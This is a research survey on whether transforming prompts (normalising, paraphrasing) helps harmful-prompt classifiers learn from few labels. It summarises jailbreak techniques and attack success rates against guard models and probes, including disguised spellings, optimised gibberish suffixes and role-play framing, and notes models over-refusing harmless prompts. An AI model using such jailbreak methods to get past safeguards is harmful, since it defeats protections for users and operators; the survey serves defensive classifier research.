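Designers with few labelled examples often train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of a pretrained language model. Hidden states are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. The probe benefits from the model's knowledge of language only if the hidden states encode that knowledge in a form the probe can use.

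Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that such probes can fail badly on harmful prompts from collections not used in training. They trained probes on the last token's hidden state, using harmful prompts from one collection and harmless instructions from another. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but a probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected only 29% of the prompts in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. Probes on larger versions of Llama and Gemma did even worse.

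The probes had apparently learned the format of the prompts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probe on Llama, trained with harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection, correctly classified only 21% of these edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the edited prompts to change their format, the same probe classified 96% to 98% of them as harmless.

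This result is weaker support for paraphrasing before a probe than it looks, because the paraphrased prompts were all harmless and a probe that flagged nothing would have scored 100%. These probes already missed most harmful prompts in an unfamiliar format, so paraphrasing might simply have led them to pass everything.

When Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models were 96.5% to 100% accurate on four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could therefore identify harmful prompts, but the probes failed to use the information that made this possible. Asking the question also transforms the input. It adds fixed text around the prompt without removing anything, and makes the model compute the answer. A probe on the hidden states that follow such a question might need fewer labels, though this experiment doesn't test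 that.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, obtained much better results from an equally simple probe. They worked with diffusion language models, which start with a row of masked tokens and fill in many at once instead of writing from left to right. They trained a linear classifier on 2,048 prompts, half of which were plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreaks. The table gives attack success rates on LLaDA-8B, counting an attack as successful if the classifier lets it through and the model complies. The last two columns involve a second classifier, described below, that reads the masked response.

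| Attack | No defence | Prompt classifier | Response classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense (puts the request in the past tense) | 50.3% | 8.6% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| ReNeLLM (hides the request inside a harmless-looking task) | 100% | 23.3% | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| DIJA (mixes the request with mask tokens) | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |

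Every PAIR prompt succeeded without a defence, but only 1.7% succeeded with the prompt classifier in place, so the classifier missed very few of them. It had never trained on a rewritten request, so most of its invariance to rewording must have come from the pretrained representation. A paraphraser could therefore add almost nothing against this attack.

Hazimeh and colleagues' results may differ from those of the earlier probes because of the harmless training prompts. They took half of these prompts from the same collection as the harmful ones, which made format a less reliable guide to the label. But they also averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt and used different language models, and no experiment separates these explanations. If the training prompts explain the difference, collecting harmless prompts in the same format as the harmful ones could help a designer more than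 any transformation. Paraphrasing all the training prompts into a single style might have a similar effect.

Accuracy also depends on which hidden states the classifier reads and how it is trained. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a workshop paper, tracks how far a prompt moves in a "harmful" direction from layer to layer. It attributes surface form to the early layers and intent to the later ones. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, a classifier that used the prompt's path through all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 95.8, against 79.4 for one that read only the embedding layer. The paper also reports that leaving out regularisation, which pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern, lowered F1 by up to 27 points when labels were few. A designer can try both methods without changing the prompt. However, Wang and colleagues found that probes on early, middle and late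 layers all failed on unfamiliar prompts, so reading later layers can't correct for training prompts whose format reveals the label.

Hazimeh and colleagues found weaker results when an attack restructured the request instead of rewording it. Their second classifier reads the hidden states at the masked response positions before the model has written anything. These states depend only on the prompt and the added masks, so they contain no new evidence about the label. The second classifier still caught most of the DIJA attacks that the prompt classifier missed, because the model had already begun to compute its answer.

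Adding masks made the prompt's own hidden states less useful to the classifier. When Hazimeh and colleagues took those states from the version with masks, average attack success across nine sets of harmful prompts rose from 11.3% to 17.6%. They got the best results by computing the prompt's states without masks and combining the two classifiers' scores. This lowered average attack success to 3.3% but raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones from 12.2% to 15.6%.

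On another diffusion model, Dream-7B, even the combined system let through 87% of the ReNeLLM attacks, compared with 2% of the PAIR attacks. The representation worked well on reworded requests but rarely revealed a request hidden inside another task. Reducing such a prompt to the user's intent could give this classifier the information it lacks, if the model doing the reduction can find the hidden request.

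## What is lost when a transformation removes evidence of harm

Reducing a prompt to the user's intent discards its wording, and milder transformations discard some of it. This can hurt a classifier because the wording may be evidence of an attack, as odd spelling was in the two-cue example. Rewriting may also change what the prompt asks for, which can make a harmful request look harmless or a harmless one look harmful.

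### Odd wording as evidence

Some of the first automated jailbreaks were easy to recognise. Attackers used software to search for a string of tokens that made a chatbot comply when they added it to a harmful request, and the strings were usually gibberish. Jain and colleagues tried to detect them by their perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ).

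Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly 90% of these strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through. When an optimised string was added to the requests, the filter caught virtually all of them, missing about 1% on one of five models. A second version, which checked the text in windows of ten tokens, missed virtually none. On ordinary instructions, the first version wrongly flagged 6.3% and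 the second 8.9%, averaged over the five models. The first version's rate ranged from 2.7% to 11.1%, depending on which model computed the perplexity.

Jain and colleagues considered blocking that many ordinary prompts untenable. If 100 of 100,000 prompts contained such a string, only about one flagged prompt in 64 would be an attack. High perplexity is more useful in combination with other cues. It is about 16 times as common in these attacks as in ordinary prompts, close to the ratio for odd spelling in the earlier two-cue example, where losing that cue raised the Bayes error by 2.2 points. A paraphraser that turns gibberish into fluent English removes this evidence before the classifier can use it.

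*Broken-Token* (2025) uses a simpler cue, the number of characters per token. A tokeniser usually keeps a common word such as "iron" whole but may split "ir0n" into several short pieces, so disguised text tends to have fewer characters per token. A normaliser that ran first would restore "iron" and remove the cue the filter relies on.

Perplexity filters do little to detect attacks written in ordinary prose. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. A perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials at five thresholds. This is weaker evidence than the number of trials suggests, because the trials reused the same prompts and the researchers define this type of jailbreak partly by its ordinary perplexity. The collection does confirm that attacks without odd wording are easy to find. Such prompts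 have no spelling cues for a normaliser to remove, so how much evidence it destroys depends on which attacks the classifier receives.

Fluent jailbreaks may contain another kind of telltale wording. In one of the paper's examples, the user tells the chatbot that it is a fictional scientist "with no safety filters". Few ordinary users write this, but a one-sentence summary of the user's intent would probably leave it out.

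### When paraphrasing changes the meaning

Language models paraphrase ordinary text fairly faithfully. *Secret Keepers* (2024) compared people's writing with rewrites by several models, and 75% of the pairs scored above 0.94 out of 1 for similarity. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 test questions, and 262 of the rewrites passed four checks, one of which tested meaning, so at most 8% failed the meaning check. The researchers also read 50 rewrites and found no changes of meaning, though a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of up to about 6%.

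Models paraphrase hateful text much less faithfully than other text. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had three open models paraphrase social media posts. Two annotators labelled 3,000 of the paraphrases, half of them from hateful posts. Almost half of the 3,000 had a different label from the original, and most of these changed from hateful to non-hateful. The models replaced slurs with polite terms, and over a third of the paraphrases no longer mentioned the group the original was about.

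Some of these changes happened because the model refused to paraphrase the post or described it instead, and the annotators counted these responses as non-hateful. Such responses made up 14% of cases for Llama-2, 11% for Mistral and 5% for Mixtral, so they can explain only a small part of the total.

Paraphrasing also made some harmless posts hateful. One post sarcastically mocked the idea that it is "barbaric" for people to defend their home, and the paraphrase presented that idea as the writer's own opinion. Paraphrasing a request can similarly remove context, such as the fact that a user asking how to pick a lock is locked out of their own flat.

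The rate for hateful posts probably overstates the problem for harmful requests. Removing a slur can make a post less hateful, but a request for bomb-making instructions is just as harmful when worded politely. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. In that study, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote 370 harmful requests as indirect or hypothetical questions, under instructions designed to prevent refusals. A second model judged that 82.4% of the rewrites kept the original intent. Some of the others had become abstract questions.

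A loss of 17.6% may still be too high for ordinary paraphrasing, because asking for a request to be rewritten as an indirect question can lead the model to soften it. Zhou and colleagues also translated the requests into another language and back, using a machine translation system that was not trained to refuse. The same model judged that this kept the intent in 91.9% of cases. The researchers call their figure for the indirect questions approximate, and the translation figure should be treated as approximate too. If the judgements are roughly right, a designer should expect rewriting to change the intent of at least several harmful requests in a hundred.

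Refusals to paraphrase need separate handling. ChatGPT sometimes responded to Jain and colleagues' harmful prompts with an apology instead of a paraphrase. A frozen classifier given only the apology would probably score it as harmless and let the request through. Treating every refusal as evidence of harm could cause far too many false alarms, because models also refuse to paraphrase some innocent text. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing* (2024), Llama-2 refused to paraphrase 4.93% of sentences from news articles because of objectionable language.

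A designer can try to catch changes of meaning by accepting a rewrite only if its embedding is close to the original's. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) tested this on posts labelled for cyberbullying, using back-translation and three methods of replacing words. The label changed in 1.5% to 6% of cases, depending on the method, when the minimum similarity was 0.5, and in 0.5% or less when it was 0.9. The researchers checked about 500 posts at a time, so the lower rates represent only a few posts. The stricter limit rejected a translation that turned "You were naive" into "You are stupid".

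When creating training data, a designer can discard the rejected rewrites. At run time, the system has to classify every prompt, so it needs a fallback, such as the original text. The similarity check might also reject some of the most useful rewrites, because removing a heavy disguise is likely to change the embedding a lot.

### Learning from softened text

Softening a harmful prompt can leave evidence of its label. If a paraphraser softens harmful prompts in a recognisable way, a retrained classifier can learn to detect the softened versions.

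Experiments by Casula and colleagues suggest how large the difference between frozen and retrained classifiers could be. In one, they labelled the paraphrases with a classifier trained on the original posts and discarded every paraphrase whose label differed from its original's. Judging by how many paraphrases remained, this classifier seems to have recognised only about 5% to 12% of the paraphrased hateful posts as hateful. The researchers also trained new classifiers on the unfiltered paraphrases, using the original posts' labels. Tested on original posts, these classifiers had an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.75 to 0.77, compared with 0.81 for a classifier trained on the originals.

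The paraphrases must therefore have kept much of the evidence about the original labels, although annotators no longer considered many of them hateful. But with the slurs gone, "woman" and "homosexual" were among the words that best indicated a hateful post, and Casula and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on the paraphrases could learn to treat such words as signs of hate.

### How many labels make up for the loss

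An extension of the formula of Turgeman and Tirer shows how many labels it takes before the lost evidence outweighs the gain. The original formula assumes that the transformation keeps the whole separation S between the classes. If it keeps only a share ρ of S, the transformed data still form two round clouds, so the same formula applies with ρS in place of S:

error ≈ Q( √(ρS) / √(1 + 1/N + k/(2ρSN) + k/(4ρSN²)) ).

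The calculation below goes beyond the paper, which assumes a lossless transformation. As before, the raw data have 2,000 dimensions and S = 2.25, and the transformation keeps 100 dimensions. If the transformation loses a fifth of the separation, S falls to 1.8 and the Bayes error rises from 6.7% to 9.0%.

| Examples per class | Raw | Nothing lost | 5% of S lost | A fifth lost | Half lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
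| 100 | 26.1% | 8.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 6.7% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 14.5% |
| Raw data become better at about | | never | 8,000 | 1,640 | 355 |

With 100 examples per class, even the transformation that loses half the separation gives a lower error than the raw data. The transformation that loses a fifth of the separation cuts the error by more than half, and it remains better than the raw data until there are about 1,640 examples per class. Beyond that, the increase in Bayes error is larger than the reduction in estimation error.

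Setting the two errors equal gives an approximate formula for the crossing point:

N* ≈ (ρd − k/ρ) / (2S(1 − ρ)).

The numerator is roughly the number of dimensions removed, minus a deduction for the lost separation, and the denominator grows with the separation lost. The crossing point therefore comes later when the transformation removes more dimensions and much earlier when it loses more evidence. A designer who adopts a paraphraser while labels are scarce may need to remove it once annotators have labelled more prompts.

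With real prompts, the crossing point probably comes earlier than in the example, because their embeddings seem to vary substantially in far fewer directions than they have dimensions. If the raw data had only 300 dimensions, a transformation that kept 100 of them and lost a fifth of the separation would stop helping at about 127 examples per class. Designers also can't easily estimate ρ from so few labels, so they can't calculate their own crossing point in advance.

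### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

A designer can choose a transformation that merges few prompts, such as character normalisation, or one that merges many, such as reduction to intent. Merging too few or too many leads to different errors, which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define for image classifiers. Suppose a classifier f labels an input x correctly, x* is a slightly changed version of x, and O is the label that people would give:

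- A sensitivity error occurs when O(x*) = O(x) but f(x*) ≠ f(x). The change doesn't matter, but the classifier changes its decision.
- An invariance error occurs when O(x*) ≠ O(x) but f(x*) = f(x). The change matters, but the classifier keeps its decision.

Sensitivity errors are common in text. Pinneri and Louizos found them in guard models, and similar behaviour occurs in chat models. Zhou and colleagues sent five versions of each request to five chat models. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of harmful requests received a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other version. The models also answered 6% to 18% of harmless prompts in the original wording but refused them in another.

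A classifier has to give the same decision to all prompts that a transformation merges. This can prevent it from giving different decisions to prompts that need the same label, but if two merged prompts need different labels, the classifier will get at least one of them wrong (an invariance error).

Tramèr and colleagues show why reducing one type of error can increase the other. Suppose the nearest image with a different label is at distance 5 from the original, while another image at distance 8 has the same label as the original. A classifier that ignores only changes smaller than 5 may still mislabel the image at distance 8, but one that ignores all changes up to 8 will mislabel the image at distance 5. This conflict arises whenever the distance measure doesn't match people's judgement about which images belong together.

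Researchers tested this on handwritten digits, where changing 20 pixels could turn a 3 into a 5. One classifier was mathematically proven to label 87% of test images correctly however an attacker changed them within a fixed limit. The researchers then edited images within that limit until people read a different digit. The classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the images edited by an algorithm and 12% of those edited by hand, the latter close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The proof assumed that changes within the limit never alter the correct label, which was false for these images.

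A paraphraser depends on a similar assumption, that texts it treats as equivalent deserve the same label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard as the classification task. By the same reasoning, a transformation that mapped all harmful prompts to one output and all harmless prompts to another would be a perfect classifier, so building it would require solving the original problem.

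A transformation can reduce the number of labels needed if it merges some prompts with the same label and very few with different labels. Character normalisation probably meets this condition better than reduction to intent, because it rarely changes what a prompt asks for. Reduction to intent removes more irrelevant variation, so it is easier to justify when there are very few labels. Tramèr and colleagues suggest data augmentation, which removes nothing from the input, as a possible remedy for both types of error.

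### Giving the classifier both versions

Giving the classifier both the original prompt and the transformed one is the safe option, but it adds dimensions. In the example with a fifth of the separation lost, each input would consist of 2,000 raw numbers and 100 transformed ones. A nearest-mean classifier trained on these 2,100 numbers would count twice each of the 100 directions that the transformation keeps, and count the other 1,900 once. Repeating the derivation of the error formula with these weights gives the last column below. This calculation is also not in the paper.

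| Examples per class | Raw only | Transformed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 7.3% |

With 100 examples per class, using both the original and transformed inputs loses about 40% of the improvement from using the transformed input alone. With 1,000, using both is better than using either alone, and with 10,000 it is almost as good as using the original alone. Using both therefore seems sensible for a designer who doesn't know how much evidence the transformation destroys. The benefit may be smaller with real text, because a paraphrase's embedding usually has as many dimensions as the original's, so including both would double the total.

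A smaller addition is to record only what the transformation changed. The system could count the characters a normaliser replaced, record whether a paraphraser refused, or compute the perplexity of the original prompt. Each of these adds a single number. In the two-cue example, knowing whether the normaliser changed anything would restore the original Bayes error of 17.8%. If one such number recovered all the lost separation in the Gaussian example, the error with 100 examples per class would be about 9%. These numbers can recover evidence in the wording, but they can't restore a meaning that the paraphraser has changed.

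Paraphrasing fewer prompts reduces that second loss. Jain and colleagues recommend combining paraphrasing with a detector, so that the system paraphrases suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. Suppose the perplexity filter flags 6.3% of ordinary prompts and paraphrasing changes the correct label of 5% of the prompts it is applied to (an invented rate). The correct label would then change for only about 0.3% of ordinary prompts, compared with 5% if the system paraphrased everything. However, a system using this filter would not have paraphrased any of the 100 fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected.

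## What experiments on text classifiers show

To test directly whether transforming prompts reduces the number of labels needed, researchers would retrain the classifier on transformed text several times, with different numbers of labels, as Turgeman and Tirer did with images. In most experiments on text, researchers have instead either retrained the classifier with a very large number of labels or transformed the input to a frozen classifier. With a frozen classifier, a gain may come only from making new text resemble the training text. Most of the experiments also use toxic or hateful comments, where the harm depends more on the wording than it does in harmful requests.

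### Retrained classifiers with many labels

The largest of these experiments, *Is preprocessing of text really worth your time for toxic comment classification?* (Mohammad, 2018), used 159,571 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, about 10% of them abusive. Mohammad trained four kinds of model on the raw comments and on 34 transformed versions, which ranged from simple lowercasing to sequences of eleven steps. Each model was trained on nine tenths of the comments and tested on the rest, in rotation, so it always had about 144,000 labelled comments to learn from.

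There was good reason to expect a gain, because a model can learn very little about a word from one example. About 65% of the distinct words in the collection appeared only once, partly because people spelled the same insults in many ways.

The four models were logistic regression, NBSVM (which combines naive Bayes with a support vector machine), a BiLSTM (a neural network that reads text in both directions) and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees). The table gives each model's errors on raw text and the percentage change after some of the transformations.

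| Transformation | Logistic regression | NBSVM | BiLSTM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (number of errors) | 6,992 | 5,946 | 6,217 | 9,864 |
| Restore disguised swear words | −2.0% | +2.3% | −4.3% | −7.9% |
| Strip all characters except letters | +2.2% | +2.1% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| Delete rare words | +3.8% | +5.0% | +5.5% | +1.9% |
| Delete every word that contains a non-letter | +25.1% | +34.7% | +26.4% | +13.5% |
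| Best of the 34 for that model | −2.5% | −0.2% | −8.1% | −9.6% |
| Transformations that reduced errors | 5 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 24 of 34 | 19 of 34 |

Deleting disguised words hurt accuracy far more than restoring them helped. Deleting "id1ot" removes the insult, while changing it to "idiot" keeps the insult and loses only the odd spelling. Deleting rare words also increased errors in all four models, so those words must have contained information the models could use.

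XGBoost made the most errors on raw text and gained the most from transformation, while NBSVM made the fewest and gained almost nothing. This fits the idea that a transformation helps a classifier that can't learn the same thing by itself. The BiLSTM fits less well, because it was nearly as accurate as NBSVM on raw text and still improved by 8%.

These best results are somewhat inflated, because Mohammad chose them from 34 attempts on the same comments. For the BiLSTM, the paper also gives two error counts, 5,897 and 5,794, for removing all characters except letters, so changes of a percent or two may be chance.

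Mohammad recommends putting the effort into choosing a good algorithm rather than transforming the input. That is sensible for a designer with 144,000 labels, for whom the theory predicts little gain from transformation, but we can't infer much from it about a designer with 300 labels.

Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *Is text preprocessing still worth the time?*, compared nine models, including pretrained transformers, on four datasets. They tried three common preprocessing techniques alone and in combination. In their most striking result, the accuracy of XLNet, a pretrained language model, on film reviews differed by 25% between the best and worst preprocessing. This doesn't show how much preprocessing improves on none, because one very bad choice could account for nearly all of the difference. *The Text Classification Pipeline*, a 2025 survey, also concludes that preprocessing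 matters for transformers, but it appears to rely on the same comparison.

Siino and colleagues also describe an earlier study with far fewer labels, in which models sorted 3,217 Indonesian reports to a water agency into five categories. All the models used BERT, a pretrained language model, to encode the text, and preprocessing made a negligible difference to most of them. This is weak evidence that, when a classifier starts from a pretrained model, having few labels isn't enough to make preprocessing useful.

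### Frozen classifiers and disguised text

Normalisation looks much better in experiments where someone has disguised the text. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) put a filter that undoes disguised spellings in front of Perspective, Google's toxicity model, which scores comments from 0 to 1. On one set of disguised comments, the score after filtering was within 0.03 of the undisguised comment's score in all but three cases, and the largest difference was 0.15.

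More recently, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, fine-tuned a small pretrained model with 124 million parameters to classify harmful Polish text, using 26,248 examples in five categories, such as crime and self-harm. They then froze the model and added a normaliser that replaces look-alike letters, turns digits back into letters, removes spaces inserted inside words and shortens repeated letters. They tested it on 520 harmful prompts, disguised in six ways. The table gives F1 averaged over the five categories. For the undisguised prompts, this average was 0.496.

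| Disguise | Also used in training? | F1 without normaliser | F1 with normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Yes | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits for letters | Yes | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Missing accents | Yes | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Spaces inside words | No | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | No | 0.296 | 0.476 |

The normaliser recovered nearly 90% of the loss from inserted spaces and repeated letters. It is designed not to restore missing accents. A heavy combination of disguises lowered F1 to 0.343, and the normaliser raised it to 0.426, recovering about half the loss.

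The classifier had learned from training examples with look-alike letters, digits and missing accents, and these disguises lowered its F1 by 0.04 on average. Inserted spaces and repeated letters lowered it by 0.14. This suggests that training on disguised copies had already provided much of the normaliser's benefit, though some disguises may also damage the text more than others.

The test set contained no harmless prompts, so the normaliser's effect on them is unclear. A program that labelled every prompt "crime" and nothing else would score 0.910 on the version of F1 that pools all the categories, since 97% of the prompts have that label. With the same thresholds as in this test, the classifier wrongly flagged 36% of harmless texts on one Polish benchmark and 86% on another, even without a normaliser. The normaliser's other rules evidently did no harm to the test prompts, because after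 it had replaced the look-alike letters, every prediction matched the one for the undisguised prompt.

Górski and colleagues also point out that their normaliser reverses disguises they applied themselves, and that an attacker who adapts would be a harder test.

Paraphrasing can also undo changes made to fool a classifier, but it alters more of the text. In *Text Laundering*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the input to frozen classifiers built on the pretrained models BERT and RoBERTa. In one test, a program altered characters in film-review snippets until RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94% to 17%, and paraphrasing restored it to almost 94%. On unaltered text, paraphrasing had effects ranging from a 2.6-point gain in accuracy to a 4.3-point loss, depending on the dataset and model. The paper describes the loss as less than 1%, but its results for news articles contradict this.

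On hate speech, paraphrasing unaltered text reduced accuracy from 93.1% to 86.1% for BERT and from 90.1% to 89.1% for RoBERTa. These percentages fit a test set of about 100 texts, so the losses amount to roughly seven texts for BERT and one for RoBERTa. The classifiers were also atypical because the researchers had planted a backdoor in them, a hidden rule that made them give a chosen answer to text in a biblical style. A small paraphraser trained on ChatGPT's output reduced accuracy more, by about 9 points for BERT and 4 for RoBERTa. A designer who replaces a large paraphraser with a small one should therefore remeasure accuracy on harmless text.

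### Rewriting at test time

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, tested rewriting on text that nobody had disguised for the experiment. They trained toxicity classifiers on Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news articles, then left them unchanged. For each new comment, a language model with 7 billion parameters wrote four alternative versions, and the system combined the classifier's predictions for all five. The researchers tried both plain paraphrasing and "in-context rewriting", which shows the language model 16 training comments and asks it to imitate them.

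The table gives the average accuracy across three unfamiliar collections of toxic and harmless text, and the accuracy on new comments from Civil Comments. BERT is the smallest of the three classifiers, and Falcon, with 7 billion parameters, is the largest.

| Input | BERT, unfamiliar | T5, unfamiliar | Falcon, unfamiliar | BERT, familiar | T5, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 53.9% | 58.8% | 59.1% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
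| With words substituted | 52.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| With translations to German and back | 62.1% | 63.4% | 59.1% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| With paraphrases | 64.7% | 67.2% | 58.9% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| With in-context rewrites | 61.1% | 63.8% | 58.1% | 91.5% | 91.9% |

Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar text by nearly 11 points and T5's by more than 8, but slightly reduced Falcon's. Larger classifiers generally benefited less, so putting a paraphraser in front of a guard model with 8 billion parameters may help little.

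When the researchers asked the rewriting model directly whether a comment was toxic, it was 71.8% accurate on the unfamiliar collections, which was better than any classifier with rewriting. On familiar comments, it was only 76.3% accurate, far below BERT and T5.

In-context rewriting improved BERT's results only on non-toxic comments. If harmful requests behaved the same way, rewriting would reduce false alarms but wouldn't catch more attacks. Rewriting may have lowered the classifier's toxicity scores for all comments, which would have much the same effect as raising the threshold for calling a comment toxic. The researchers didn't compare the systems at an equal false positive rate, so it's hard to say how much of the gain a different threshold alone would have achieved.

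O'Brien and colleagues trained BERT on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the data and compared the gains from rewriting the input with the gain for the full set. The gain was largest with the full set for detecting toxicity, with 10% for judging whether reviews are positive or negative, and with 20% for sorting news by topic. The differences were generally small, and the researchers conclude that rewriting is only marginally more useful when data are scarce.

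This isn't strong evidence against the theory, because the classifiers were frozen and may have handled unfamiliar text poorly however many labels they were trained on. The full training sets also contained tens of thousands of examples, so even 5% was probably over a thousand labels.

Rewriting every comment four times takes a lot of computation, but the benefit levelled off after two rewrites. The system could also skip comments the classifier was already sure about. When it used in-context rewriting on only the two thirds of toxicity comments that BERT was least sure about, BERT kept about 60% of its gain on the unfamiliar collections.

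### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

Paraphrases can also help an operator choose a threshold without changing the classifier or its input. Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, tried this on five guard models (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4). The audit started from 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. At their default thresholds, the models rejected 5% to 92% of harmless paraphrases of these prompts. The rates would presumably be much lower for ordinary traffic.

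Punjabi's method assumes that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, which means that each is equally likely to get the highest score. A harmless prompt with nine paraphrases therefore has a one in ten chance of scoring highest, so a rule that flags a prompt only when it outscores all nine has a false positive rate of 10%. This holds for any classifier and needs no harmful examples, which makes the method attractive when labels are scarce. The guarantee fails if paraphrasing consistently raises or lowers scores.

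With thresholds calibrated on paraphrases, the models' false positive rates were between 11% and 23%. One model's rate fell more than sevenfold, but the rate seems to have risen for the model that had rejected only 5% of paraphrases by default. Detection of harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five models caught only 10–14%, so they flagged harmful requests about as often as harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%, which Punjabi takes as a sign that it alone has learned to ignore rewording.

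Changing a threshold that applies to all prompts can't improve a classifier, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

| Average score of harmful prompts | Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 84.1% |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes most of the false alarms, but the classifier then misses half the harmful prompts. The probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one is still 92%. If better training raises the average score of harmful prompts to 3, that probability increases to 98%, and the classifier can use the threshold of 2 while catching as many harmful prompts as it originally did at 1. A transformation reduces the number of labels needed only if it improves the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in this way.

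Punjabi sets a separate threshold for each prompt, so a harmful request that scores 0.9 can pass because its threshold is 0.95, while a harmless question that scores 0.4 is blocked because its threshold is 0.35. Per-prompt thresholds can therefore make a classifier worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The five models may already have been poor at separating these prompts, since the harmless ones were chosen to look suspicious.

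### Generating more training examples

A designer with a few labelled attacks can use a language model to write more attacks for training the classifier, instead of rewriting each user's prompt. Peng and colleagues tested this approach on six jailbreak strategies. Their best method fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, on the observed attacks, the generated variants and harmless prompts from WildChat.

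With one example per strategy, this reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on modified versions of the strategies, averaged over three chat models. The modified versions included several disguises that a normaliser or decoder could undo. One strategy used Caesar ciphers and character codes in training but Morse code in the test, and the modified version of another replaced letters with digits or used Base64. The guard model blocked most of the modified attacks without transforming the input at run time.

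A changed threshold probably can't explain this result. Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after fine-tuning to keep the refusal rate the same, and refusals of WildChat prompts rose only slightly. However, the original Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat, so some of the improvement may come from learning what harmless WildChat prompts look like. An attack counted as successful only if the chat model gave a harmful answer, so the success rate isn't the same as the share of attacks the classifier missed.

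Simpler defences didn't generalise as well. Filters made of text patterns written by a language model were very effective against familiar attacks but much less effective against modified ones. Logistic regression on embeddings also did noticeably worse on the modified attacks. The experiment didn't include a normaliser, which might help a small classifier of that kind even if it added nothing to a fine-tuned guard model.

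The number of generated variants mattered a great deal, but variants are easy to produce only if a model will write them. When Górski and colleagues tried to generate prompts about self-harm, the provider's safety filter let through only 14 of 200, and they had to build the rest from templates.

Mechanical changes to training text have a less consistent effect. In early runs, Górski and colleagues added typos, removed accents and substituted look-alike letters and digits in the training examples for three pretrained models. On the undisguised Polish prompts, F1 rose from 0.601 to 0.611 for one model and from 0.158 to 0.211 for another, but fell from 0.282 to 0.269 for the third. Each score probably comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

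Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, described in 2025, on synthetic data. The system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38% and computation by 23.7%. These results show that synthetic data can be used to train a strong classifier, but not how many human labels it replaced. The system checked the chatbot's answers as well as the prompts, so the figures don't measure a prompt classifier alone.

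### The missing experiment

None of these studies retrains a classifier on transformed harmful requests and varies the number of labels. Such an experiment would need several versions of the classifier, all with the same labelled prompts:

| Version | Training text | Text at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Original | Original |
| Retrained | Transformed | Transformed |
| Frozen | Original | Transformed |
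| Combined | Original and transformed, side by side | Original and transformed, side by side |
| Augmented | Original, plus transformed copies | Original |
| Generated | Original, plus new variants from a language model | Original |
| Direct | None | Original, with a question asking the rewriting model whether it is harmful |

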